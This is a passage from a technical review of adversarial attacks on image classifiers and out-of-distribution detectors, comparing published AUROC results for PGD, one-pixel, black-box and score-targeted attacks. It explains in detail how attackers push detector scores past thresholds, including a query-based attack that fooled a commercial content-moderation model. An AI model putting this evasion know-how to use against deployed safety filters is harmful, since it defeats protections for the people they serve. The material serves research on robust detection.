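A detector score that is nearly useless on one image can be quite effective when averaged over 50. Suppose the score has an AUROC of only 0.60 on single images, and the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves with the same spread. Attacked images then score about 0.36 standard deviations lower on average. For the average of 50 images, this difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which is enough to catch about 81% of batches in which every image is attacked, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

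The advantage shrinks when attacked images are rare. Zhou and colleagues measured how often their method flagged batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images when only some of them were PGD images with a budget of 4/255:

| Share of attacked images | Combined method | VD alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 40% | 0.900 | 0.998 |
| 20% | 0.350 | 0.778 |
| 0% | 0.038 | 0.060 |

The simpler statistic did better in the mixed batches. Larger batches help, but not without limit. According to Zhou and colleagues' analysis, halving the share of attacked images requires about four times as many effective samples, where a reference set of n images and a batch of m count as

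$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{n+m}$$

With 100 reference images, a batch of 50 gives 33 effective samples and a batch of 1,000 gives 91. The number stays below 100 however large the batch is. In tests with this reference set and a PGD budget of 8/255, the method detected 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000 when 10% of the images in each batch were attacked. When only 1% or 2% were attacked, it had little power at any batch size tested.

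Zhou and colleagues also tested an attack that tries to evade detection by reducing the combined statistic while still fooling the classifier. With batches of ten PGD images and a budget of 4/255, this attack lowered the detection rate from 100% to 82%. With batches of 20, the rate was still 99.8%.

A flagged batch doesn't show which images are responsible, and it doesn't prove that there was an attack, because harmless differences from the reference set can also raise the statistics. The method suits a service that receives a stream of images and can send a suspicious batch for inspection. It can't replace a detector that has to decide about each image before the classifier's label is used.

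### One-pixel images

None of the defences listed in Morshed and colleagues' review of one-pixel attacks is a standard out-of-distribution detector. There seems to be no published AUROC for maximum softmax probability, energy, Mahalanobis distance or nearest-neighbour distance on images with one altered pixel, although a study outside the review may have measured one. The smallest sparse attack that Zhou and colleagues tested changed ten pixels.

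The review does describe detectors built specifically for one-pixel attacks. The most successful used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. On microscope images from breast-cancer diagnosis, it detected 100% of the attacks, though it also raised false alarms on image artefacts. It used the Minkowski distance, which for an image x and its reconstruction $\hat x$ is

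$$d_p(x,\hat x) = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - \hat x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

A simplified example suggests why p = 7 was the best setting. A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 values. If the network rebuilds each one with an error of 0.05, and an attack then raises the error at one pixel to 0.80, the distance with p = 1 increases from 204.8 to 205.6, or less than half a percent. With p = 7, it increases from 0.16 to 0.80, because the high power makes the largest error dominate. A speck of dust could have the same effect, which would explain the false alarms.

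This kind of detector checks for an odd pixel, whether or not that pixel affects the classifier, so the 100% figure isn't evidence that a score computed from the classifier's features or logits would do equally well. The images also came from a narrow medical dataset, where an isolated bright pixel may be easier to recognise than in ordinary photographs.

Morshed and colleagues' other detection figures are harder to interpret. They report a detection rate of over 99% for an exhaustive search on MNIST, which takes a lot of computation. For OPA2D, a system that both makes and detects one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, they list a detection figure of 49.41%, but in a column of attack success rates. They also give a rate of 81% for OPA2D, which seems to refer to people recognising the attack. For a method that removes suspicious pixels, they give 98.6% as the rate of successful defence in one place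 and as the detection rate in another. These percentages can't be ranked against each other, because repairing an image is a different task from flagging it.

The results for DeepFool and PGD suggest how the standard scores might respond to one-pixel attacks. A one-pixel search that stops as soon as the label changes would probably leave the image near the border between classes, as DeepFool does, and a softmax detector could well flag it. A search that continues until the wrong class is very probable would make the classifier more confident in its mistake, as PGD does. The stopping rule might therefore affect detection more than the number of pixels changed, but this is an untested guess.

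## What happens when the attack targets the detector itself?

An attacker who knows about the detector can raise an outlier's score until the detector accepts it, or lower an in-distribution image's score until the detector flags it. In these tests, it is clear which images are outliers, so AUROC measures how well the detector's scores separate them from in-distribution images after the attack has altered one or both groups.

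### Early demonstrations

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, ran 100 steps of PGD on outliers and showed them to two detectors for CIFAR-10. One was ODIN, a post-hoc detector that divides the logits by a large constant, nudges the image to raise the top probability and uses that probability as its score. The other was a confidence-calibrated classifier, which learns from artificial outliers to spread its probability evenly when an image fits no class. With thresholds that accepted 95% of in-distribution images, the detectors accepted these shares of the attacked outliers:

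| Outliers | ODIN, 8/255 | Calibrated classifier, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated classifier, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 46.4% | 97.4% | 47.5% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 42.5% | 98.7% | 45.4% |
| MNIST | 72.6% | 4.6% | 99.8% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 20.9% | 4.2% | 21.9% |

Without an attack, ODIN caught more than 78% of the outliers in every set. The attack raised the probability of a randomly chosen class, without using ODIN's score. This worked because both detectors treat a high probability as a sign of a normal image.

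The lower figures are less reassuring than they look. ODIN's success in detecting attacked random noise depended on the network, and with a different one it missed nearly all of it. The calibrated classifier still caught many outliers when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on how much the attack could change an image. Without that limit, an attacker could replace the outlier with a photograph of a truck, so the failure points to a weak attack. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the classifier's gradients were uninformative.

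They also attacked a classifier that had been trained on PGD images made from CIFAR-10 photographs. PGD with a budget of 8/255 made it assign a label chosen by the attacker to 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, but to 87.9% of random-noise images. Its training had protected it much less against attacked outliers than against attacked inliers.

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked the detector score directly, both to make in-distribution images score like outliers and to make outliers score like in-distribution images. The classifier was a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as near outliers. The attack raised the Mahalanobis distance of a CIFAR-100 photograph of a crab from about 1,000, typical of in-distribution images, to about 2,800, typical of the outliers. It lowered the distance of a CIFAR-10 airplane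 from about 2,800 to 600. Fort also attacked SVHN images of house numbers, but only to make the detector accept them as in-distribution.

For the AUROCs, Fort attacked 128 outliers in up to 30 small steps along the sign of the gradient, and estimated each score at the point where the largest change was 1/255:

| Detector score | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | SVHN, no attack | SVHN, attacked |
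|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.943 | 0.275 | – | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.980 | 0.413 | 0.994 | 0.345 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 | 0.718 | 0.972 | 0.432 |
| CLIP | 0.947 | below 0.10 | – | – |

The detector built on CLIP was the easiest of the four to fool. CLIP is a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector uses it to compare the image with the names of the in-distribution and outlier classes, so it needs no training on either dataset.

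A change of one brightness level was enough to produce these results partly because Fort attacked the images after they had been enlarged. The transformer takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so the software enlarges each CIFAR photograph first, which gives the attack 442,368 values to change instead of 3,072. When Fort changed the original small images instead, Mahalanobis distance fell only from 0.980 to 0.931. Relative Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.901 and lost its advantage. Someone who can only submit a CIFAR-sized file is limited to the weaker attack, but a system that accepts large photographs lets the attacker change all those values.

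Fort recommends averaging the scores of several networks. With Mahalanobis distance, the attack lowered two networks to 0.561 and 0.549 separately, and to 0.687 when their scores were averaged. With Relative Mahalanobis distance, the pair scored 0.786 under attack. Fort lists this as a loss of 9.05 points from the unattacked 0.977, but the difference is 19.05 points.

### Attacking one side or both

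Much of the earlier testing used small budgets, attacked only one group of images, or aimed at the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used 8/255 and ran three separate attacks on each detector's own score: on the in-distribution images, on the outliers, and on both. They averaged the results over eight outlier sets: MNIST, Tiny ImageNet, Places365, two other collections made up largely of scenes (LSUN and iSUN), birds, flowers, and photographs of single objects (COIL-100). These are their AUROCs for detectors without any defence, with CIFAR-10 as the training set:

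| Detector | No attack | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, maximum softmax probability | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Vision transformer, Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.951 | 0.427 | 0.446 | 0.025 |
| Vision transformer, OpenMax | 0.984 | 0.346 | 0.291 | 0.004 |
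| OpenGAN on features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |

OpenMax recalibrates the logits class by class, and OpenGAN trains a separate network to tell in-distribution images from outliers, including artificial ones.

Mahalanobis distance was the best detector on unaltered images. When the attack altered only the outliers, the detector did no better than guessing. When the attack altered the in-distribution images too, the detector almost always ranked outliers as more typical than in-distribution images.

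Attacking both in-distribution images and outliers is harsher than attacking only one group, because the scores move towards each other. Suppose an in-distribution image scores 0.90, an outlier scores 0.60, and an attack can shift either score by 0.20. Attacking only the outlier raises it to 0.80, still below 0.90, and attacking only the in-distribution image lowers it to 0.70, still above 0.60. Attacking both leaves the outlier at 0.80 and the in-distribution image at 0.70, which reverses their order. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe this as effectively doubling the attacker's budget.

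Lyons Keenan and colleagues consider an attack on one group more realistic, and most attackers would want either to slip something past the detector or to set off false alarms. They call the combined attack on a self-driving car more speculative, but argue that an attacker capable of both could make the detector's output very hard to trust. The column for both attacks is best read as a measure of how far the scores can move, and it isn't comparable with a figure from another study that attacked only outliers.

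Even the one-sided results in the table may be too favourable to the transformer. PGD took only ten steps, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues checked whether that was enough on three defended models, but not on this one. With inliers attacked, OpenMax had an AUROC of 0.339 at 4/255 and 0.346 at 8/255. The larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does, so the worst-case AUROC cannot be higher at 8/255, and the attack there must have fallen short of the worst case. Another experiment on the transformer used Tiny ImageNet as the training set and 100 steps at 4/255. Attacking outliers then reduced the AUROC of maximum softmax probability from 0.924 to 0.040 and that of Mahalanobis distance from 0.954 to 0.208. Ten steps at 4/255 on CIFAR-10 had reduced them only to 0.280 and 0.571. The change of training set may explain some of the difference, but too few steps is a likely reason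 too.

Training on natural outliers doesn't help either. Outlier Exposure retrains a classifier on extra outliers so that its predictions for them have low confidence. In tests by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, such a classifier for CIFAR-10 separated house numbers from in-distribution images with an AUROC of 0.997. Forty steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced this to 0.042 when applied to the inliers and to 0.000 when applied to the outliers. For CIFAR-100 outliers, which are much harder to separate, the AUROC was 0.906 without an attack and below 0.004 under either attack.

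### The picture in 2026

Newer post-hoc detectors still have this problem. In May 2026, Stoica and colleagues attacked several of them with 40 steps of PGD on OpenOOD's ResNet-18 classifiers, to compare them with their own smoothing method. One attack lowers the scores of in-distribution images, and the other raises the scores of outliers. The next table gives the AUROCs, averaged over six outlier sets. The detector fDBD, from 2024, estimates how far an image's features are from the borders between classes.

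| Training set and score | 2/255, lowering | 2/255, raising | 4/255, lowering | 4/255, raising | 8/255, lowering | 8/255, raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 0.684 | 0.578 | 0.487 | 0.251 | 0.279 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 0.723 | 0.552 | 0.512 | 0.229 | 0.208 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10, ODIN | 0.691 | 0.526 | 0.504 | 0.259 | 0.248 | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-10, fDBD | 0.762 | 0.695 | 0.589 | 0.435 | 0.355 | 0.179 |
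| CIFAR-100, softmax | 0.497 | 0.431 | 0.324 | 0.218 | 0.185 | 0.057 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 0.488 | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.227 | 0.021 | 0.052 |
| CIFAR-100, ODIN | 0.540 | 0.528 | 0.278 | 0.314 | 0.048 | 0.109 |
| CIFAR-100, fDBD | 0.547 | 0.512 | 0.329 | 0.304 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

On unaltered images from the same six sets, *OpenOOD v1.5*'s results for this type of network give maximum softmax probability an AUROC of about 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.79 on CIFAR-100. A perturbation of two brightness levels (2/255) is therefore enough to take the CIFAR-10 detector most of the way to random guessing, and the CIFAR-100 detector below it. AUROC understates the damage on CIFAR-10. When the outliers are attacked at 2/255, maximum softmax probability still has an AUROC of 0.578, but its FPR95 is 0.926, close to the 0.95 that random scoring would give.

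Using logits instead of softmax probabilities makes little difference here. Energy does slightly better than maximum softmax probability in some columns and worse in others. On CIFAR-10, fDBD degrades most slowly as the perturbation grows, but at 8/255 it too does far worse than random guessing.

On CIFAR-10, raising the scores of outliers harms detection more than lowering those of in-distribution images, for every score and budget in the table. One possible reason is that a top probability very close to 1 has almost no gradient, which would make it harder for an attack to lower. Energy shows the same gap but doesn't flatten out this way, so this can't be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-100 the gap is mostly small, and for energy and ODIN it reverses at the two larger budgets.

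Stoica and colleagues write that ODIN on CIFAR-100 does worse against the score-raising attack at 4/255 (0.278 versus 0.314), but their table reverses the two figures. The table is probably right, because it fits their explanation that ODIN nudges every image towards a higher score, which they expect to give it some protection against attacks that raise scores.

Whether attacks on outliers or attacks on inliers do more damage also depends on the score. In Azizmalayeri and colleagues' results for the vision transformer, maximum softmax probability suffered more from attacks on outliers (0.172, against 0.448 for attacks on inliers), while Mahalanobis distance suffered more from attacks on inliers (0.136 against 0.495). Mahalanobis distance therefore looks far better than maximum softmax probability when outliers are attacked but far worse when inliers are, so a developer who tests only one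 kind of attack could choose the wrong detector.

### Why the target matters

When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked OSAD's classifier, its detector's AUROC barely changed, but attacking the detector itself brought it close to guessing. They found the same pattern in their own defence, ATD, again with in-distribution images attacked:

| Attack on ATD | Classifier's accuracy | Detector's AUROC |
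|---|---|---|
| PGD on the classifier | 62.2% | 0.918 |
| PGD on the detector | 84.7% | 0.837 |

ATD's AUROC was 0.943 without an attack, so the attack on the detector lowered it about four times as much as the attack on the classifier did.

Attacking the classifier is a poor test of the detector because the attack can succeed completely and leave the detector's AUROC almost unchanged. PGD on the classifier's loss tends to make a wrong class very probable. A detector that accepts high-confidence images will still accept the attacked image, which counts as correct here because the image is still in-distribution.

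*TriScore* combines three signals from a frozen classifier. In its main tests, it has a better average AUROC over ten attacks than 15 other post-hoc detectors on each of four ImageNet networks. All ten attacks target the classifier, and the paper describes its protocol as non-adaptive. On PGD images for a ResNet-50, TriScore has an AUROC of 0.616, compared with 0.574 for maximum softmax probability. Because these images were made without regard to the detectors, the figures don't show how well either detector would do against an attacker trying to change its score.

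### Attacks without the detector's gradients

All the results so far assume white-box access. Evidence on weaker attackers is thinner, and most of it comes from defended detectors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also ran their transfer and Square Attack checks on HALO, their own defence, with house numbers as the outliers. They adapted Square Attack to keep only changes that moved the entropy of HALO's probabilities in the desired direction. HALO's AUROCs were:

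| Attack at 8/255 | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| PGD on HALO | 0.786 | 0.817 | 0.575 |
| PGD images made for ATD | 0.906 | 0.904 | 0.835 |
| Square Attack, 1,000 iterations | 0.889 | 0.897 | 0.808 |

The two black-box attacks did about a quarter to two fifths as much damage as PGD when they altered only one group. Their effect was still large enough to matter, particularly when they altered both groups.

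Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered outlier images to fool seven other detectors, then tested ATD on them. ATD's AUROC fell from 0.943 to between 0.914 and 0.940. The images made against the undefended transformer with Mahalanobis distance were among the least effective. But they used single-step FGSM because, they argue, its images transfer better, so the experiment doesn't test transfer from a multi-step attack.

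Neither experiment shows how an undefended post-hoc detector would perform against such an attack. It would probably do badly, given how well PGD images made for one ordinary CIFAR-10 network fooled a separately trained copy. But that result is about labels, and a change to an image that carries over to another network's label may not carry over to its detector score.

Sehwag and colleagues tested an attack under conditions closer to those a real attacker would face. Their target was a content-moderation model sold by the company Clarifai, and they could see only the probabilities it returned for "safe" and four kinds of objectionable content. They started with 30 images of handwritten digits, clothing and random noise, all of which the model had labelled safe. By estimating gradients from the probabilities, they got every image labelled as each of the four objectionable kinds, with about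 3,000 queries on average. The model had no separate detector, but its average confidence in the false labels was 0.7, high enough to pass many softmax thresholds.

### One pixel against a detector score

No published test seems to have used a one-pixel search to raise or lower an out-of-distribution detector's score. The closest are the sparse attacks that Zhou and colleagues ran, which changed 10 to 100 pixels. They present these as a check on whether their batch method works against a different kind of attack. The attack they designed to evade the method used PGD.

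A rough calculation suggests how strong a one-pixel attack might be. At 8/255, PGD can change the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each on a scale from 0 to 1, by a total of about 96. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, for a total of 3. If all values influenced the score equally and in proportion to the change, the one-pixel change would have the same effect as PGD with a budget of a quarter of one brightness level. None of the studies tested a budget that small, but in Fort's low-resolution experiment, a budget four times as large lowered the result for Mahalanobis distance only from 0.980 to 0.931.

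The estimate is crude, because a few pixels can matter far more than the rest and one large change may affect a score very differently from many small ones. Still, it suggests that a one-pixel search would mainly succeed on outliers that already score close to the threshold. Near outliers would then be more vulnerable than far ones, and the share of outliers that cross the threshold would be a more useful result than the AUROC, which might barely change.

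## Why are these inputs harder to detect than natural outliers?

If an attack alters an outlier to maximise a detector's score and finds the best change within its budget, the result can't be easier to detect than the original image. There is no such guarantee for an image altered to fool the classifier, because that attack doesn't optimise the detector's score. Whether such an image is harder to detect than a natural outlier depends on the attack, the score and the network.

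### The worst case within a budget

The highest score an attacker can give an outlier x is

$$S_\varepsilon(x) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} S(x+\delta) \;\ge\; S(x)$$

The inequality holds because the attacker may leave the image unchanged (δ = 0). Every outlier that passed the threshold before the attack still passes it afterwards. No outlier ranks lower against any in-distribution image than it did before, so AUROC can't rise. The same argument applies to attacked inliers, with a minimum in place of the maximum.

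The guarantee applies only to an outlier and its own altered version. For example, if an attack can raise the score of a house number from 2 to 5, the attacked image is still easier to flag than an unaltered photograph of an apple that scores 6. The guarantee also doesn't cover how far the score will rise. If the score is the same for every change within the attack's budget, the attack can't raise it at all.

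It also applies only to the true maximum of the detector's own score. A real attack may not reach that maximum, or may maximise a substitute score instead, and PGD's random start can even leave an outlier with a lower score than it began with. Researchers can prevent this last problem by keeping the original image whenever it scores higher.

Natural outliers are easier to detect because nobody chose them for the scores the detector would give them. If one change in a million would make the detector accept an outlier, a random change will almost never reveal that weakness, but a successful attack will.

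### How small changes add up

The inequality doesn't explain why scores move so far under changes that people can't see. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model gives part of the answer. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights $w_i$. The largest change that an L-infinity budget allows, and the standard deviation of the change from moving each value up or down by ε at random, are

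$$\Delta_{\max} = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|, \qquad \sigma_{\text{random}} = \varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 3,072 weights of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the coordinated change is 0.96 and the typical random change is 0.017, a ratio of 55. When the weights are equal, this ratio is the square root of the number of input values, whatever the budget. It would be 665 for the 442,368 values that Fort's vision transformer receives, which fits his finding that attacks on the enlarged images did far more damage than attacks on the small originals.

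Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training on random noise protects a network. An ordinary network for handwritten digits mislabelled 89.4% of FGSM images with a budget of 0.25. A network trained with random noise of the same size still mislabelled 86.2%, whereas one trained on FGSM images mislabelled 17.9%. On average, random noise doesn't change a weighted sum, so a network can tolerate a lot of it and still be vulnerable to the coordinated change.

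Whether a shift of 0.96 crosses the threshold depends on how far the image's score is from it. In the linear model, the budget needed to cross that gap is its size divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 30.72 here. A gap of 0.5 takes about four brightness levels, but a gap of 5 takes about 41. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a similar condition for linear classifiers, in which small changes suffice when the classifier's output is small compared with the length of its weight vector. High dimension alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a small change will work. As an objection to the linear explanation, *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers did not always suffer from adversarial examples.

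The effect of a one-pixel attack can't accumulate across pixels in this way. At average weights, the attack moves the score by at most 0.03. To match the coordinated change, the pixel would need about 32 times the average weight, or about 3% of the total instead of 0.1%. In practice, the effect is usually smaller because few pixel values can change by the full range. Su and colleagues' successful changes averaged about half the range, which would move the score by about 0.016 at average weights, roughly as much as random noise across the whole image.

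Su and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on whether networks' sensitivity has to come from many small changes adding up. Accumulation clearly isn't necessary for the images where changing one pixel fools the network. But these are a minority of the original CIFAR-10 test set, while PGD fools the network on almost every image, so accumulation still looks like a good explanation for the difference in success rates. A one-pixel attack works only if the image is already near a decision boundary or one of its pixels has unusual influence.

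### Where real networks depart from the linear case

In a linear model, a pixel has the same influence whatever the other pixels show. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* measured how far neural networks depart from this by comparing the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line to the FGSM image, and found an average error of more than 250%.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, found steadier behaviour when they measured something else. The difference between the logits of the true class y and a wrong class t depends on the features only through one direction, $w_t - w_y$:

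$$z_t(x) - z_y(x) = (w_t - w_y)^{\top} f(x) + b_t - b_y$$

When a successful perturbation was scaled up from zero, the features moved along this direction at a nearly constant rate over the relevant range. The two results can both be right, because thousands of individual gradients can change while their combined effect in one direction stays steady. PGD also computes its direction from many gradients, whereas FGSM uses only one. So small effects still seem to accumulate even though the networks are not strictly linear.

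When Roth and colleagues also added random noise to images that PGD had altered, the logits tended to move back towards the true class. The noise would have had no effect on average in a linear model, so this reversal must come from the network's curvature. The reversal suggests that the attack depends on a precise combination of changes that noise can partly disrupt.

For one-pixel changes, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* followed the effect through a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Each layer of such a network produces a stack of grids, called feature maps. If $F_{i,k}$ is map k in layer i for the original image and $F'_{i,k}$ is the same map for the altered one, the propagation map is

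$$PM_i = \max_k \left(F_{i,k} - F'_{i,k}\right)$$

with the maximum taken separately at each position. It shows where in the layer the altered pixel makes a difference, and how large the difference is. Each layer combines neighbouring positions, so the affected area can widen from one layer to the next. These are the four examples:

| Image | Effect in the last layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled "automobile" | Strong over more than a quarter of the map | Attack succeeds |
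| Cat | Almost invisible | Label unchanged |
| Horse | At least as strong as in the successful attack | Label unchanged, confidence falls from 99% to 52% |
| Airplane | Similar to the horse | Label unchanged, confidence falls from 100% to 99% |

The linear calculation treats a pixel's influence as a single number, but the airplane example shows that a pixel can disturb the last layer strongly and hardly affect the label. The mean differences in each layer were also very similar for the 318 successful and 682 failed attacks. Success seems to depend on whether the disturbance points towards another class, which can't be determined from its size.

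The pixel's location also matters a great deal. On the ResNet, a successful colour change still worked 31.3% of the time when moved to a neighbouring pixel, but only 3.1% when moved to a random one. LeNet, a much simpler network, gave similar figures (33.1% and 4.9%). The paper attributes this to neighbouring pixels sharing most of their receptive fields, the patches of the image that feed each unit in a layer.

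None of these experiments measured a detector score. A disturbance that barely affects the label might still shift the features enough to change the Mahalanobis distance, and the airplane image would be a good one to test this on.

### Why confidence is a poor guide to PGD images

PGD has no reason to stop when the classifier's label changes. The gradient of its loss with respect to the logits is

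$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_c} = \begin{cases} p_c & \text{for a wrong class } c \\ p_y - 1 & \text{for the true class } y \end{cases}$$

When the true class and a wrong class each have a probability of 0.5, the gradient of the loss is 0.5 for the wrong class's logit and −0.5 for the true class's. When the wrong class reaches 0.99, these become 0.99 and −0.99, so the gradient that widens the gap between the logits has almost doubled, although the attack has already succeeded. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so each step still moves the pixels by the full step size.

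Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, tracked the top probability and largest logit during attacks on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They made 1,000 altered images with each of two iterative attacks, one closely related to PGD, and aimed each image at a chosen wrong class. The average top probability reached about 100% within a few steps, but the largest logit kept rising during all 100 steps. In one example, the network labelled three altered versions of a photograph of an arctic fox as "radio", each with 100% confidence, although their logits were very different.

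This probably explains why energy does even worse than maximum softmax probability on ImageNet's PGD images, where both scores rank nearly every attacked image above the unaltered ones. A probability can't exceed 1, and many ordinary photographs already score close to that, whereas energy has no upper limit and keeps rising with the largest logit. Ozbulak and colleagues suggest flagging images whose logits are higher than those of genuine photographs. This can catch attacks that keep raising the logits, but an attacker can avoid being flagged by stopping sooner.

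High confidence also comes partly from ordinary training. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) trained networks to give low confidence to images altered within an L-infinity budget, so that a confidence threshold could reject them.

DeepFool's images stay closer to the border between classes, which helps maximum softmax probability detect them. Lorenz and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.869 on CIFAR-10, but it should be close to 1 if the images were exactly on the border, where no class can have a probability above 0.5. One possible reason for the gap is that real borders are curved, so DeepFool's last step can carry an image well past them. Maximum softmax probability does even worse on ImageNet, perhaps because the classifier is also unsure about many ordinary photographs.

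### Are one-pixel images more like DeepFool's?

Su and colleagues recorded the average confidence of the wrong labels their attacks produced. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, the non-targeted attack gave these results, which they compared with published figures for FGSM:

| Network | One pixel | FGSM, all pixels |
|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 57% | – |
| Network in Network | 60% | 93% |
| VGG | 54% | 90% |

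These averages suggest that many one-pixel images lie close to a border, where a softmax detector would flag a good share of them. This inference is based on the classifier's confidence, not on measurements of a detector.

Su and colleagues stopped their targeted searches on the Kaggle images at 50% confidence. If they used the same rule in the searches that produced the low figures, stopping early may explain those figures as much as the one-pixel limit does. Even with that rule, average confidence on the Kaggle images was 65% to 79%. Changing a single pixel could make the classifier assign one photograph of a dog to any of the nine other classes, each time with almost 100% confidence, so a softmax detector would accept all nine versions.

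### What Mahalanobis distance adds

Mahalanobis distance detects many PGD images that look entirely normal to a confidence score. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, traced its success on outliers to information that the classifier hardly uses. They rotated the 512 features of a CIFAR-10 ResNet into new directions, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. If $y_i$ is an image's deviation from the mean along direction i and $\lambda_i$ is the variance there, the squared distance is

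$$d^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{512} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Dividing by the variance makes the narrow directions count heavily. Kamoi and Kobayashi then tested how much the broad and narrow directions contribute to classification and to the detection of house numbers:

| Directions used | Classification accuracy | AUROC for house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| The nine with the most variance | 94.1% | 0.881 |
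| The other 503 | 20.5% | 0.941 |

The nine feature directions with the highest variance are enough for classification, but detection depends entirely on the other 503. The AUROCs, unlike the accuracies, were measured after subtracting the nearest class mean from the features. Without the subtraction, the 503 directions gave almost the same AUROC (0.939).

Images altered by FGSM also varied more than unaltered ones along the narrow directions. Fooling the classifier doesn't require keeping the features normal along these directions, because the logits barely depend on them. PGD keeps altering the image long after the label has changed, so it may move the features far from normal. DeepFool makes only a small change, and Mahalanobis distance does no better than chance at detecting the ImageNet images it alters.

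However, this explanation is incomplete. On ImageNet, the same score detects PGD images almost perfectly but is also close to chance on FGSM images with the same perturbation budget. The size of the pixel changes therefore can't explain the difference, and Kamoi and Kobayashi's observation about FGSM on CIFAR-10 may not apply to larger networks.

*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) still uses the idea that small pixel changes leave abnormal features to justify testing its detector on adversarial examples. The detector did worse than the standard Mahalanobis method on CIFAR-100 images from DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, two attacks that look for a minimal change. The paper attributes this to unstable covariance estimates in a space with many classes.

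Mahalanobis distance loses its advantage when the attack targets the score itself. The gradient then includes the division by $\lambda_i$, so it weights the narrow directions as heavily as the detector does, and PGD can move an outlier's features back towards normal values along them. A slight push along a narrow direction is enough to lower an inlier's score sharply. This may be why, with this score, attacks on inliers hurt the vision transformer tested by Azizmalayeri and colleagues more than attacks on outliers did.

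### Detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that flagging an altered image is closer in difficulty to labelling it correctly than it might seem. In this proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust on an in-distribution image x at budget ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. Given such a detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2 on at least as large a share of images.

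The classifier works as follows on an image x′ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search for an image within ε/2 of x′ that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

The search in step 2 always finds an image, because the detector accepts the original x, which is within ε/2 of x′. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance and has accepted the image, so the image's label must be correct. The same reasoning shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

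A converse construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier would give any other image within ε/2 a different label. It also rejects unaltered images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its accuracy on ordinary images can be much lower.

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. Lee and colleagues' results for their Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 imply a robust accuracy of at least 81% at a budget of 20/255. If that held against every attack, there would be a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, but the best known one had 59%. The results for 12 of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined implied a classifier better than the best at the time, though one by only two percentage points (7% against 5%). The main reason for these results is that most of the developers had tested their detectors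 on fixed attacks, not on attacks designed to evade them.

The theorem doesn't make these claims impossible, because the classifier it constructs is impractically slow. Step 2 searches a region with thousands of dimensions for an image that the detector accepts, and for a neural network no efficient method is sure to find one. If this extra computation could make a classifier much more robust, a good detector might exist without an equally good practical classifier. Tramèr knows of no way to achieve this, and notes that classifiers trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images already label all of their training images correctly under attack. They are less robust on new images, which suggests that they need more data, not more computation. Because the construction needs no extra training data, Tramèr thinks there is good reason to doubt a detector that implies an implausibly robust classifier.

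Results with mathematical guarantees closely match the predicted factor of two. One certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. This is weaker support than it seems, because more computation can help with certification. Given unlimited time, one could check every image within the perturbation budget.

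The theorem helps explain why detectors that do well on natural outliers can fail on classifier-fooling images. A detector can flag most images of house numbers without being robust, but to flag every successful attack it must solve a problem close to robust classification. The theorem doesn't cover attacked outliers, since it assumes the original image has a correct label.

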